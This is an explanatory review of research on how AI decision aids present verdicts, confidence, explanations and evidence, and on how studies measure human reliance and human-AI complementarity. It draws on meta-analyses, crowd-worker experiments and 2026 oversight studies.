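# Recommendation, evidence or explanation: how AI decision aids should present what they know

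## What can an AI aid show, and how is its effect measured?

An AI decision aid is a computer system that gives a person information about a case and leaves the decision to them. For example, it may show a doctor a suggested diagnosis beside a scan, a judge a defendant's risk score, or a loan officer an estimate of whether an applicant will repay. An aid can present an answer, a probability, a reason, or evidence that the person can use to work out an answer. Experimenters compare these forms mostly by counting how many cases people get right with each.

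### The forms of advice

Suppose a person is fact-checking a chatbot's statement that the Sydney Opera House opened in 1975 (it opened in 1973) and has to mark it as accurate or inaccurate. The least an AI aid can show is its answer, or verdict, such as "Inaccurate". A verdict that names an action, such as refusing a loan, is usually called a recommendation.

The aid can add its confidence, a stated probability that the verdict is right, such as 85%. This number is useful only if the aid is calibrated, meaning that about 85% of the verdicts given 85% confidence are right. The aid can also add an explanation of why it reached the verdict. For example, the explanation might be that the sentence makes one checkable claim, a date, and that a page on the building's history gives a different date. In other tasks, an explanation may be highlighted words in a text or similar past cases with known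 outcomes.

Evidence is material about the case itself that the person can inspect, in this example a link and a quoted line that dates the opening to 20 October 1973. An aid that shows this material but withholds its verdict, reasoning and confidence offers evidence-only assistance. Explanations often cite evidence, so the two can look similar on screen. But an explanation includes the reasoning from the quotation to the verdict "inaccurate", while a person given only the evidence has to do that reasoning themselves.

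*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, describes a fact-checking aid whose parts can be switched on and off. The model splits a sentence into claims, searches the web, picks out quotations, reasons about each claim and rates the sentence. It does this 50 times. The majority rating becomes the verdict, and the share of usable runs that agree with it becomes the confidence. One group of participants rated sentences without help, and nine other groups each saw a different display. These displays included search results alone, search results with selected quotations, the verdict alone, the verdict with its confidence, and the full output. Another showed two full outputs, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was not.

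An aid might show more than this. Lai, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making*, surveyed the design choices in more than 100 papers. They list facts about the model as a whole (its overall accuracy, what data it learned from) and features of the workflow, such as whether people can ask for advice only when they want it. Some of the studies showed no prediction at all, partly because the researchers only wanted to know whether people understood the model, and partly because they wanted to leave as much of the decision as possible to people. Lai and colleagues also complain that experimenters tend to test one or two elements at a time, often because a new explanation technique has just become available, so little is known about how the elements work together.

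### The usual experiment

The typical participant is a crowd worker, someone who does small tasks through an online platform. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured reliance on AI advice by what people did, and 20 of them used lay people or crowd workers, with about 309 participants on average. About half of the studies list this as a limitation. It matters most where the task imitates a professional's job. For example, predicting whether a defendant will reoffend has been a common task, partly because the datasets are public, but how a crowd worker uses a risk score may tell us little about how a judge would use it.

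Any experiment of this kind needs an unaided baseline, a measure of how well people do without the AI. Jain and colleagues got theirs from a separate group, but it is more common to get it from the same people who later see the AI's advice. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) sketch an example in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. In it, 200 participants each read 20 defendants' profiles and predict who will be re-arrested, then repeat the task for the same 20 with the AI's recommendation, half of them with one type of explanation and half with another. Of the 22 studies in the 2026 review, 20 had people answer before they saw the advice and 4 showed the advice from the start (some did both).

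The two-step design lets the experimenter see which answers changed. But having to answer first may itself alter how people treat the advice, and some designers use it as a remedy for that reason. Results from a two-step experiment may therefore not carry over to a product that shows its verdict straight away.

Participants also need a reason to try. Guo and colleagues include the reward in the description of the experiment as a scoring rule, which assigns a payoff to each combination of choice and true answer. Checking an AI takes effort, and Raees and Papangelis cite work in which people followed wrong advice less often when a right answer was worth a lot to them. An experiment that pays the same for careful and careless answers could well make an aid look more misleading than it would be in a job where mistakes have consequences.

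Experimenters usually control the AI's error rate. Some simulate the AI by writing its outputs by hand, and seven of the 22 studies did some version of this. Lai and colleagues note that simulation lets researchers set the accuracy and even the type of error, but risks including errors that no real system would make. Other experimenters run a real model and pick cases on which it does worse. Otherwise, if an AI is right 95% of the time and each person sees 20 cases, the average person sees only one error, which is too few to learn how people handle errors.

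Jain and colleagues chose their test cases by the AI's confidence. Their AI was right on 87.7% of 1,918 sentences taken from answers by Google's Gemini models, but they compared the displays on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, and it was right on only 60.5% of those. They chose these because a system could decide the confident cases by itself and send people the rest, an arrangement known as selective automation. The results therefore describe the aid where it was least confident and don't show what would happen across all 1,918 sentences.

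### What to count

Overreliance means following the AI when it is wrong. Underreliance means rejecting the AI, or failing to use it, when it is right. Appropriate reliance means following the AI when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. Error recovery is the share of cases the AI gets wrong in which the person still answers correctly. Complementarity, the most demanding of these standards, requires the person and the AI together to be more accurate than either alone, and experiments often fail to find it.

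A simple identity ties these together. Let p be the AI's accuracy, q1 the person's accuracy on the cases where the AI is right, and q0 the person's accuracy on the cases where it is wrong (so q0 is error recovery). Then

team accuracy = p × q1 + (1 − p) × q0

In an invented example, an AI is right on 80 of 100 cases, each with two possible answers. People alone get 65 right. Different groups of people then use two aids, A and B, built on the same AI.

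| | Aid A | Aid B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers where the AI is right (80 cases) | 76 | 70 |
| Right answers where the AI is wrong (20 cases) | 3 | 12 |
| Right answers in all | 79 | 82 |
| Final answers that agree with the AI | 93 | 78 |

For aid A, q1 is 0.95 and q0 is 0.15, so the identity gives 0.76 + 0.03 = 0.79. For aid B, q1 is 0.875 and q0 is 0.60, which gives 0.70 + 0.12 = 0.82. Both aids raise people's accuracy well above 65%, but only B raises it above that of the AI alone. With B, people change 10 of the AI's right answers to wrong ones and correct 12 of its errors, a net gain of two. With A, they change 4 right answers to wrong ones and correct 3 errors. In general, the team beats the AI exactly when people correct more errors than they introduce, that is, when (1 − p) × q0 is larger than p × (1 − q1).

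This inequality also shows how much the result depends on the experimenter's choice of items. If q1 and q0 stay fixed as the AI improves, users of aid B are more accurate than the AI alone until its accuracy reaches about 83%. Above that they are less accurate than the AI, because there are fewer errors to correct and more right answers to spoil. For aid A the threshold is 75%. In practice q1 and q0 would also change, since people notice how often an AI fails. Even so, two laboratories could test the same aid on people who behave the same way and reach opposite conclusions about complementarity because one chose cases that were harder for the AI.

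The identity is simple arithmetic, but it can be used to check published figures. In the study by Jain and colleagues, participants who saw search results and quotations were right on 79.3% of the sentences where the AI's verdict was right and on 64.0% of the others. Since the AI was right on 60.5% of sentences, the weighted average is 73.3%, which matches the reported overall figure. For the unaided group, the corresponding figures of 71.3% and 61.5% combine to 67.4%, but the paper reports 69.3%. The gap is fairly small, but it is about half the size of the improvement the study reports for evidence, so it would be useful to know the cause.

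### Why trust and agreement will not do

Asking people how much they trust an aid is a poor substitute for establishing the true answer to every case, though it is easier. Lai and colleagues point out that trust is an attitude and reliance a behaviour, and that workload, time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence also affect reliance. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between scores on a trust questionnaire and how often people followed the AI's advice, which leaves more than four fifths of the variation unexplained. That measure of following includes bad advice as well as good.

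In the same study, people who used the underlying evidence tended to trust the system less, and those who used its explanations tended to trust it more, though both effects were fairly small. One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". An aid whose users check its claims carefully may therefore score lower on a trust questionnaire.

Some studies measure intentions. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), which compares a dashboard with a chat interface for industrial tasks, measures "intended reliance", the participants' stated willingness to use the system for later decisions. This is useful to know, but it can't be compared with a count of how often people accepted wrong advice, even though both are called reliance.

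Agreement rates at least record behaviour, but a higher rate can come from a worse aid. In the invented example, people agree with the AI in 93 cases with aid A and in 78 with aid B, and A is the worse aid. Accuracy alone can also mislead, because it can rise when people are no better at telling when the AI is right. Someone who follows the same AI at random 60% of the time, and otherwise gives the opposite answer, can expect to get 56 of the 100 cases right. If they follow it 90% of the time, they can expect to get 74 right, a gain of 18 points with discernment still at zero. *On the Interdependence of Reliance Behavior and Accuracy* (Schoeffer et al.) makes this argument in general form, and adds that two interventions can raise accuracy by the same amount even if one makes people follow the AI more and the other less. The random follower can never do better than the AI alone, however often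 they follow it, and a test that measured only the gain over unaided people would not show this.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a similar pattern in real data. Adding explanations increased appropriate reliance overall. People followed right advice more often with explanations than without (74.6% against 69.9%), but they overrode wrong advice about as often (37.7% against 40.0%, a difference well within chance). The paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad. It found no sign that explanations pushed people towards the AI any less when it was wrong.

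### One word, several definitions

Researchers count different things on each side of this split, so splitting the results this way doesn't settle the question. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) notes that appropriate reliance is not well defined in the literature, and Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues write in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* that it lacks a common definition and an agreed way to measure it. Three years after they proposed one, Raees and Papangelis still found three views of appropriate reliance in use.

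Ten of their 22 studies take what they call the traditional view, which looks only at the AI's verdict and the final answer. Another ten take the "appropriateness" view of Schemmer and colleagues, which also needs the person's first answer and counts only the cases where either the person or the AI, but not both, was right to begin with. It yields two numbers. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases with a wrong first answer and right advice in which the person switches to the right answer. Relative self-reliance is the share of cases with a right first answer and wrong advice in which the person stands firm. The remaining two studies take a "dominance" view, which asks whether the technology's influence did good or harm. Here is how the three label four of the eight possible sequences:

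| First answer | AI verdict | Final answer | Traditional | Appropriateness | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial underreliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial overreliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental overreliance |

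Someone who takes good advice and corrects a mistake thus shows "appropriate reliance" in one paper and "beneficial overreliance" in another. The top row matters more for comparing results, because on the traditional view a person who was wrong from the start and whom the AI failed to correct counts as overreliant, even though the AI may have had no influence.

Jain and colleagues deal with that problem through the baseline. They count overreliance only where people do worse with the aid than unaided people do on the same sentences. In the invented example, suppose that unaided people get 11 of the 20 cases wrong where the AI errs. Users of aid A get 17 wrong, six more than unaided people. Users of aid B get 8 wrong, so B causes no overreliance on this definition, while the traditional count gives it eight instances. For underreliance, Jain and colleagues use no baseline and count every wrong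 answer where the AI was right, so their rates of overreliance and underreliance are not on the same scale.

Both of Schemmer and colleagues' measures are needed because an explanation can raise one and lower the other, so either alone could mislead. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included similar examples raised relative AI reliance compared with explanations that only marked the important features of a case, meaning people took good advice more often. They also lowered relative self-reliance compared with no explanation, meaning people rejected bad advice less often.

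Guo and colleagues raise a more basic objection, that the usual definition can indicate both underreliance and overreliance at once. With Aid A, for example, users score 79 and the AI alone scores 80, so they would have done better by always following it, which sounds like underreliance. But 17 of their 21 mistakes came from accepting wrong verdicts, which is overreliance by definition. Guo and colleagues instead define the reliance level as the probability that a person goes with the AI when its answer differs from the person's own first answer. They compare this with the reliance level of an ideally rational chooser who knows from the available information how likely each answer is to be right.

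They then measure the loss in payoff and split it in two. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the better of person and AI alone scores 80, an ideal chooser scores 90, and real participants score 82. Suppose also that an ideal chooser who had to follow the AI exactly as often as the participants do would score 88. The ideal chooser therefore beats the better party alone by 10 points. Participants lose 2 of those points by following the AI too often or too rarely ("reliance loss") and 6 by following it in the wrong cases ("discrimination loss"). Telling people how accurate the AI is might reduce the reliance loss. Reducing the discrimination loss requires helping them tell the cases apart or giving them a stronger reason to look.

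These measures don't fit evidence-only assistance well. The ideal chooser's 90 is a ceiling only if the aid adds nothing beyond the case and the verdict, and a web search does add something. A good quotation can correct a person who was wrong along with the AI, which is the second row of the table, but the appropriateness view excludes that row. The screen also shows no verdict to follow or reject. Jain and colleagues therefore split the results by the verdict that the AI reached but did not show, so that q1 and q0 keep their meaning. They concede that the split is rough, since the quotations may be sound even when the AI drew the wrong conclusion from them.

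## Do people with AI advice outperform the better of the two alone?

On average they do not. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis, which statistically pools the results of many studies. It found that in experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, people with AI advice did better than people without it, but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. Experiments from 2026 with stronger AI models suggest that people still get many items right that the AI gets wrong, but fewer once they have seen the AI's answers.

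### The average effect

Vaccaro and colleagues searched three databases for papers that appeared from January 2020 to June 2023. A paper had to describe an original experiment and report, in numbers, how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone and how well the two did together. The search returned 5,126 papers, and 74 met the criteria. These contained 106 experiments and, because many experiments tested several conditions, 370 effect sizes. Requiring all three figures rules out studies that compare people with and without an AI but never test the AI by itself, which Vaccaro and colleagues say is common in work on generative AI. It also rules out tasks that a person or an AI can't do alone.

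They expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, with a small correction for bias. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Their main analysis compared the person and AI working together with whichever had the higher average alone, and found g = −0.23 (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). In an experiment where participants' scores have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the team would score 2.3 points below the better of the two alone.

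The same teams outperformed people alone (g = 0.64, 0.53 to 0.74). Vaccaro and colleagues call this gain "human augmentation" and complementarity "human-AI synergy". The relevant comparison depends on the available options. If the law requires a judge to decide, judges with the aid should be compared with judges without it. A company that is free to let the AI decide alone should compare the team with the AI. The figure for augmentation may be too high, because tests for publication bias suggested that studies in which the team beat people alone were more likely to be published. The tests found no sign of this bias in the main comparison.

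The average combines very different results. Vaccaro and colleagues estimate that 97.7% of the variation between effect sizes reflects something other than sampling error. In decision tasks scored by accuracy, 140 of 315 effect sizes (44%) were positive, so people with AI advice outperformed the better of the two alone fairly often, even though the average was negative.

### Who is better alone

The best predictor of whether the team would beat both the person and the AI was which of the two did better alone. The team beat both when the person was better (g = 0.46, interval 0.28 to 0.65). When the AI was better, the team did much worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54, −0.71 to −0.37), though still better than people alone. Vaccaro and colleagues had not pre-registered this comparison, so it should be treated with some caution, but the two effects differ by a full standard deviation, which is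 hard to put down to chance.

An experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong, which the meta-analysis includes, shows the pattern across different tasks with the same interface, participant pool and AI accuracy (73%). When judging whether hotel reviews were fake, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which is worse than the AI alone. When classifying photographs of birds, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, which is better than either alone.

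Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. A simpler explanation may account for part of the result. In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision. Someone who is better than the AI can therefore ignore most of its advice and needs only a few good corrections to do better than either alone. But someone who is much worse has to accept almost all of the advice just to match the AI, and each mistaken objection lowers accuracy.

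The average effect of −0.23 depends on which tasks researchers chose. The AI alone did better than the person alone in 249 of the 370 effect sizes, about two thirds. If the proportions were reversed, a rough weighting by number of effects would give an average of about +0.13. The average is a fair description of the experiments, but it doesn't apply to every person with an aid.

Results also differed significantly by type of task. When people chose between options or gave a number, g was −0.27. When they created something, such as a text or an image, it was +0.19, but that estimate comes from only 34 effect sizes and its interval includes zero (−0.09 to 0.48). Results also improved with the year of publication, from −0.56 in 2020 to 0.11 in 2023, though Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as only suggestive.

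Only three of the experiments divided the work between people and AI in advance, and they supplied four effect sizes. In one, Hemmer and colleagues trained a model to classify images and to estimate how well a person would classify the same ones. The model classified the images on which it was predicted to do better, and people classified the rest. Together they were right on 84% of images, compared with 67% for people alone and 75% for the AI alone. But in another experiment, people who edited AI summaries produced worse ones (5.5 out of 7) than people who wrote their own (5.8). Four effect sizes are too few to show that dividing the work helps.

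### What the referees objected to

*Nature Human Behaviour* published the referees' comments and the replies in its *Peer Review Information*. The first submission covered about 25 papers, compared performance by a ratio, and included new experiments on writing web pages with GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI. The referees asked for a wider range of years and an analysis of which features were associated with success. The revised version had no experiments and became the meta-analysis of 74 papers.

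One referee doubted that the combination should be judged against the better of the two alone. The referee wrote that in most tasks either the person or the AI is clearly better on average, so a combination is unlikely to beat the better one. People supervise AI in high-stakes work because they worry about rare but serious errors, and average performance doesn't capture the benefit of catching them. Vaccaro and colleagues replied with five papers in which the combination beat both. They also added the comparison with people alone and a passage recommending measures that weight errors by how serious they are.

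The five papers answer the claim that complementarity is unlikely, but not the point about rare errors, which the revised paper largely concedes. Suppose an AI misreads 10 of 1,000 scans, and three of those errors are missed cancers. A doctor who reviews its work catches all three but unnecessarily recalls eight healthy patients. The team makes 15 errors, so a meta-analysis of average performance would record it as worse than the AI alone, even though most hospitals would prefer the team.

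Another referee objected to the term "weak synergy", which the draft used for cases where people with AI did better than people alone. The referee pointed out that Google, Word and Photoshop also help people do better than they would alone, and that nobody would call this synergy, since the software gains nothing. Vaccaro and colleagues adopted the term the referee suggested instead, "augmentation".

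### Explanations and confidence across studies

The meta-analysis has an obvious bearing on how an aid should present its advice, because 142 of the effect sizes came from conditions with an explanation and 101 from conditions that displayed the AI's confidence. Neither feature accounted for the differences between results:

| Display | Effect sizes | g against the better party alone | 95% interval |
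|---|---|---|---|
| With explanation | 142 | −0.25 | −0.43 to −0.06 |
| Without explanation | 228 | −0.21 | −0.41 to −0.01 |
| With confidence | 101 | −0.12 | −0.31 to 0.07 |
| Without confidence | 269 | −0.29 | −0.50 to −0.08 |

Vaccaro and colleagues conclude that researchers "may wish to de-emphasize this line of inquiry" and study the division of labour instead. This advice goes further than the evidence supports, although if explanations reliably produced large gains, that would probably be visible in the 142 effect sizes.

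A moderator is a feature that might account for differences between results, such as the presence of an explanation. Studies with explanations also differ from those without them in task, participants and AI. Suppose that explanations raised g by 0.2 in every experiment, but researchers tended to add them in tasks where the AI was far ahead of people and g would otherwise have been 0.2 lower. The two groups of studies would then have the same average g, hiding the benefit. An experiment can avoid this problem by randomly assigning people to see an explanation or not, with the same cases and the same AI.

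The analysis could also miss an effect because the results vary so much. The true effects have an estimated variance of 1.19, or a standard deviation of about 1.1, which is large compared with a benefit of 0.2. The estimates favour showing confidence by 0.17. This difference isn't statistically significant and could easily be chance, but the data don't rule out a useful benefit.

Finally, the coding was yes or no, so it put highlighted words, prose and similar examples in one category. The analysis also used overall performance, which can hide opposite effects when the AI is right and when it is wrong. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that features interact, for instance that the effect of an explanation depends on the type of AI, but say they had too few studies to detect this.

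### Learning from feedback

A reanalysis of the same 74 papers, *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026), found signs of one such interaction. It also found that participants mostly had no chance to learn which cases the AI was reliable on. The typical study was a single session with a median of 30 cases, no practice and no outcome feedback, so participants never saw the right answer after a case. Only 10 of the 74 studies had conditions with such feedback, and only three of those tracked how people's use of the AI changed over time.

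Without feedback, g was −0.17 (95% credible interval −0.37 to 0.00), compared with 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) with feedback. Berger and colleagues call this evidence tentative. The difference was larger in conditions that also had explanations, where g was −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) without feedback and 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) with it. In conditions without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

Their account of this is plausible. An explanation may show which features of a case the AI used, but a newcomer can't tell whether those features are a good guide. After seeing the right answers to enough cases, the person can learn, for example, that the AI is usually wrong when it relies on a particular feature. In three studies with data on individual cases, participants came to agree more with a better-performing AI over time, but only when they had informative signals to learn from.

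The evidence for this account is weaker than the paper's title implies. None of the studies randomly assigned participants to get feedback or not, so the studies with feedback may also differ from the others in other ways. Adding each of the original moderators to the analysis in turn didn't change the direction of the results, but this can't rule out differences that nobody coded. The positive estimate for explanations with feedback is based on 24 effect sizes, and its interval includes zero. Berger and colleagues also count 172 effect sizes with explanations, while the original paper has 142, although they say they took that coding from the original data.

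Still, their finding weakens the case for abandoning explanations, since the pooled null result may combine a loss in one setting with a gain in another. It also raises the practical problem that, outside the laboratory, the right answer may come years later or never. An experimenter already has the answer and can show it to a crowd worker after every case, but a judge who keeps a defendant in jail doesn't find out whether that person would have offended if released. Berger and colleagues acknowledge that late or noisy feedback would help less.

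### Strong language models

Most of the experiments in the meta-analysis predate the use of large language models as advisers. Two papers from 2026 test such models on harder and more varied tasks. Rishub Jain, the first author of the Google DeepMind fact-checking study, led both, so they are not independent of it or of each other. Both papers are about oversight of AI, in which people judge whether an AI system's output is true, safe or honest.

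*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, May 2026) compared more than 420 lay participants with GPT-5-mini, a smaller OpenAI model from 2025, on questions involving specialist knowledge, fact-checking, long documents and the detection of deception. The AI was right on 68.9% of the test items, and a majority vote of participants was right on 49.9%. People were right where the AI was wrong on only 8.9% of items, so even picking the right answer whenever either had it would have added at most about nine points to the AI's accuracy.

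Xu and colleagues used selective automation, in which a rule assigned each item to the person or the AI based on how confident each was. The rule left between 93% and 99% of items to the AI. In practice, this added 0.4 points, a gain far too small for a study of this size to distinguish from chance. On the deception tasks, the AI's confidence was no higher for right answers than for wrong ones, so the rule had no useful basis for assigning items.

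Xu and colleagues then showed participants the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, for the items on which it was least confident. Participants' accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's 37.7%. It rose by 17.4 points on items the AI got right and by 5.3 points on items it got wrong, though the smaller gain was not statistically significant.

The paper calls this pattern overreliance, but it doesn't meet Jain and colleagues' stricter definition, because participants did no worse with the two answers than without them. However, they made little use of the second answer, and tended to settle on the first one they read even when the second was correct.

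In a different kind of help, a model split a question into parts and asked people to answer the ones it was unsure of. Accuracy rose by 25 points on questions about long documents but not at all on deception tasks. When asked whether the AI in a conversation about gardening was deceiving the user, the model produced subtasks about gardening.

### The gap between possible and achieved complementarity

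Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, repeated the exercise in October on a larger scale, with 3,957 items from eight datasets and 416 online raters. They chose datasets on which a screening model scored below 70%, so that people would have errors to correct. Three raters judged each item, and their most common answer counted as the committee's. Unaided committees were right on 62.5% of items, and Anthropic's Sonnet on 65.3%. The committee was right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of items, and the reverse was true on 15.5%. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would be right on 65.3 + 12.7 = 78.0%.

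This is a ceiling, and the distance to it overstates how much people's knowledge could improve on the AI's answers, because some of people's correct answers must have been lucky guesses. On questions with two possible answers, a coin flip would be right on half of the AI's errors, so a perfect choice between Sonnet's answer and a coin flip would reach almost 83%. Many of the items had more than two possible answers, so luck accounts for less of the 12.7% than it would if they all had two.

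Shi and colleagues offer a better comparison, between human-AI pairs and a pair of AIs. On held-out items, pairing people with either Sonnet or Google's Gemini gave a ceiling of 78.1% to 79.1%, while pairing the two models gave 74.9%. The models' errors also overlapped more with each other than with people's. This suggests that people contribute something a second AI would not, although random mistakes by people would also reduce the overlap.

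They then tested two kinds of assistance. One showed up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, each with a short rationale, in random order and without any confidence. The other used Gemini to split the question into subtasks, most of which it had already filled in. The results look modest until one separates the items by whether the model was right:

| Committee | Right overall | Right where the model was wrong | Right where the model was right | Ceiling with a perfect choice |
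|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided, compared with Sonnet | 62.5% | 36.7% | about 76% | 78.0% |
| With Sonnet's candidate answers | 61.7% | 20.6% | about 84% | about 72% |
| Unaided, compared with Gemini | 62.5% | 36.2% | about 78% | 76.6% |
| With Gemini's subtasks | 64.5% | 21.8% | about 89% | about 71% |

(Figures marked "about" are calculated from the published ones.) Showing the candidate answers hardly changed overall accuracy, but it cut accuracy by 16 points where Sonnet was wrong. The ceiling fell by nearly six points, so the display removed some of the benefit of having a person involved. Showing the subtasks raised overall accuracy by two points but also lowered the ceiling.

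Seeing alternatives did little to protect people from the model's mistakes. On two of the datasets, Shi and colleagues looked at cases where Sonnet's top-ranked candidate was wrong and another candidate was right. Raters who picked a listed answer chose the right one only 11% of the time on one dataset and 16% on the other, which is worse than picking at random from a list of three. The raters can't have been deferring to the model's ranking, because it was hidden and the candidates were in random order. Perhaps the wrong answers that appeal to a model also appeal to people, or the rationales for those answers were more persuasive.

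Shi and colleagues call these observational comparisons, not measured effects of assistance. They collected the conditions in separate studies over the summer of 2026, and their records don't show that they assigned people at random. On one dataset, 11 people gave all the unaided ratings and 43 gave the ratings made with subtasks. "Wrong" also refers to the model's answer when tested alone, which could differ from what raters saw. On the fact-finding questions, where accuracy with candidate answers fell by 26.3 points, the model could search the web when tested but not when assisting.

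Small differences in data processing also affected the results. On one dataset, the unaided committees had about seven votes per question because older ratings were included, while the aided committees had about three. Larger committees vote more accurately, so the extra votes reversed the apparent effect of assistance until the researchers removed them.

In both papers, candidate answers helped when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, Xu and colleagues found a small and uncertain gain, while Shi and colleagues found a large fall. The choice of items may explain the difference. Xu and colleagues showed candidates only on the items where the AI was least confident. Unaided people were right on just 28.4% of those items, so bad advice had less room to lower their accuracy. Shi and colleagues showed candidates on every item, including those where the AI was confidently wrong. The models,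 tasks and number of candidates also differed, so this explanation is a guess.

Choosing between the human's answer and the AI's after both had answered achieved little of the possible gain. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure, calibration method and human-AI pairing. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the test results, the average was 0.3 points below the better of the two alone. Such a rule needs confidence to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Given one right and one wrong answer, Sonnet's stated confidence was higher for the right one about 73% of the time, and agreement among the human raters was higher for the right one about 64% of the time, where chance is 50%. Shi and colleagues propose changing what people see before they judge, by asking for their own answer first or by showing evidence without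 the AI's verdict, as Jain and colleagues had done.

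## Does an explanation improve on the bare verdict?

Designers add explanations to AI advice hoping that people will notice when the reasons make no sense and reject the verdict. In most experiments this hasn't happened. Explanations tend to make people accept the verdict more often whether it is right or wrong, so overall accuracy hardly changes. Exceptions include large mazes with the AI's route drawn in and, in a 2026 study, law-school logic questions. Researchers have proposed two accounts of when explanations work, one based on the effort of checking and the other on whether checking is possible.

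### More acceptance, right or wrong

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, pointed out a weakness in the early evidence for explanations. Several studies had found that people decided better with explained advice than alone, but the AI in those studies was more accurate than the people. In one study, people looking for fake hotel reviews were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with the AI, while the AI alone was right 87.0%. Such gains may only mean that people followed the AI more often.

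Bansal and colleagues therefore picked cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Some crowd workers judged whether each of 50 beer or book reviews was positive or negative, with help from an AI that was right on 84% of them. Others answered 20 questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, with an AI that was right on 65%. Some people worked alone, some saw the AI's verdict and its confidence, and the rest also saw an explanation, with about 100 people in each condition. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted the words that counted most towards the verdict. For the LSAT questions, it was a one- or two-sentence argument that a researcher had adapted from a preparation book or written to match. On the reviews, workers earned a bonus for scoring above 90%, which they couldn't do just by following the AI.

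The verdict and confidence were enough for complementarity on all three tasks. On the beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time alone, 89% with the verdict and confidence, and 88% when highlighted words were added. No explanation on any task did significantly better than the verdict and confidence alone, even though workers saw the right answer after every case, which the reanalysis by Berger and colleagues suggests explanations need in order to help.

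On the beer reviews and the logic questions, this null result arose because explaining the verdict raised accuracy where the AI was right but lowered it where the AI was wrong. The AI was right on 42 of the 50 beer reviews, so for the two effects to cancel out, accuracy on the other eight had to fall by about five times as many percentage points as it rose on the 42. That is plausible, because people who saw only the AI's verdict and confidence must already have been right on at least 87% of the 42, which left little room for improvement. On the book reviews, explanations instead raised accuracy by about 5% where the AI was wrong, perhaps because most of its errors were on reviews that people found easy and participants had learned to rely on it less.

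Explanations probably raise acceptance in both cases because this kind of highlighting supports whatever verdict the AI has reached. On one book review, the AI wrongly predicted "positive" and highlighted the most positive sentence, so a reader who stopped there could miss the negative ending. Few people seem to have used the explanations as a check. In a sample of written comments, 42% of participants who had seen explanations mentioned using them, but only 5% said they used them to check the AI's reasoning, while 9% said they used the highlights to skim the text.

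Bansal and colleagues also tried highlighting reasons for both answers whenever the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with the AI less often on those cases, but they weren't significantly more accurate. People who doubted the verdict still had to work out the right answer. Replacing the AI's highlights with phrases chosen by a person didn't improve accuracy either, although on the beer reviews, 70% of the people who saw these phrases rated the assistance useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the verdict and confidence.

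### Is checking worth the effort?

These results may mean that people are unwilling to put effort into using explanations. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) cites several experiments in which most participants didn't engage with the explanations, and describes expert board-game players who often ignored both an AI assistant's recommendations and the reasons for them. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argues that ignoring an explanation can be a sensible choice. A person can solve the case alone, use the explanation to check the verdict, or accept the verdict unchecked. Accepting takes almost no effort, so people will check only if the effort of checking is small compared with how much they value a right answer.

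The incentive to check an AI's verdict can be weak. Suppose the AI is wrong one time in five and each right answer earns 50 cents. Someone who always accepts the verdict can expect 40 cents per case, so perfect checking adds only 10 cents. If a right answer earns one cent, perfect checking adds a fifth of a cent, and few people would search a large maze for that amount.

Vasconcelos and colleagues ran maze experiments with 731 participants in all. Each maze had four marked exits, only one of which was the true exit, and a simulated AI named one of them. Its accuracy was usually 80%, close to the 83.5% that people achieved alone in a pilot. Some participants also saw the AI's route drawn on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, the route passed through a wall.

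On mazes of 10 by 10 and 25 by 25 squares, the drawn route made no clear difference to overreliance, but on 50 by 50 mazes it reduced overreliance and raised accuracy. This fits the account, because a large maze takes long to solve but a drawn route through it is fairly quick to follow.

They then made the explanation harder to use by replacing the drawing with a list of moves ("left, up, right...") that gave the same route but had to be traced through the maze. People accepted more wrong verdicts with the list than with the drawing, and about as many as with no explanation. They also made errors more obvious by turning the route blue after it passed through a wall. The 15 people who saw this version accepted none of the wrong verdicts, though that is a very small sample.

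Raising the bonus from one cent to 50 cents per maze also reduced overreliance. In the last experiment, participants chose between 100 credits for a maze with only the AI's verdict and a smaller reward for a maze with the verdict and an explanation. They gave up about 17 more credits for the explanation on medium mazes than on easy ones, and about 19 more for a drawn route than for a written one.

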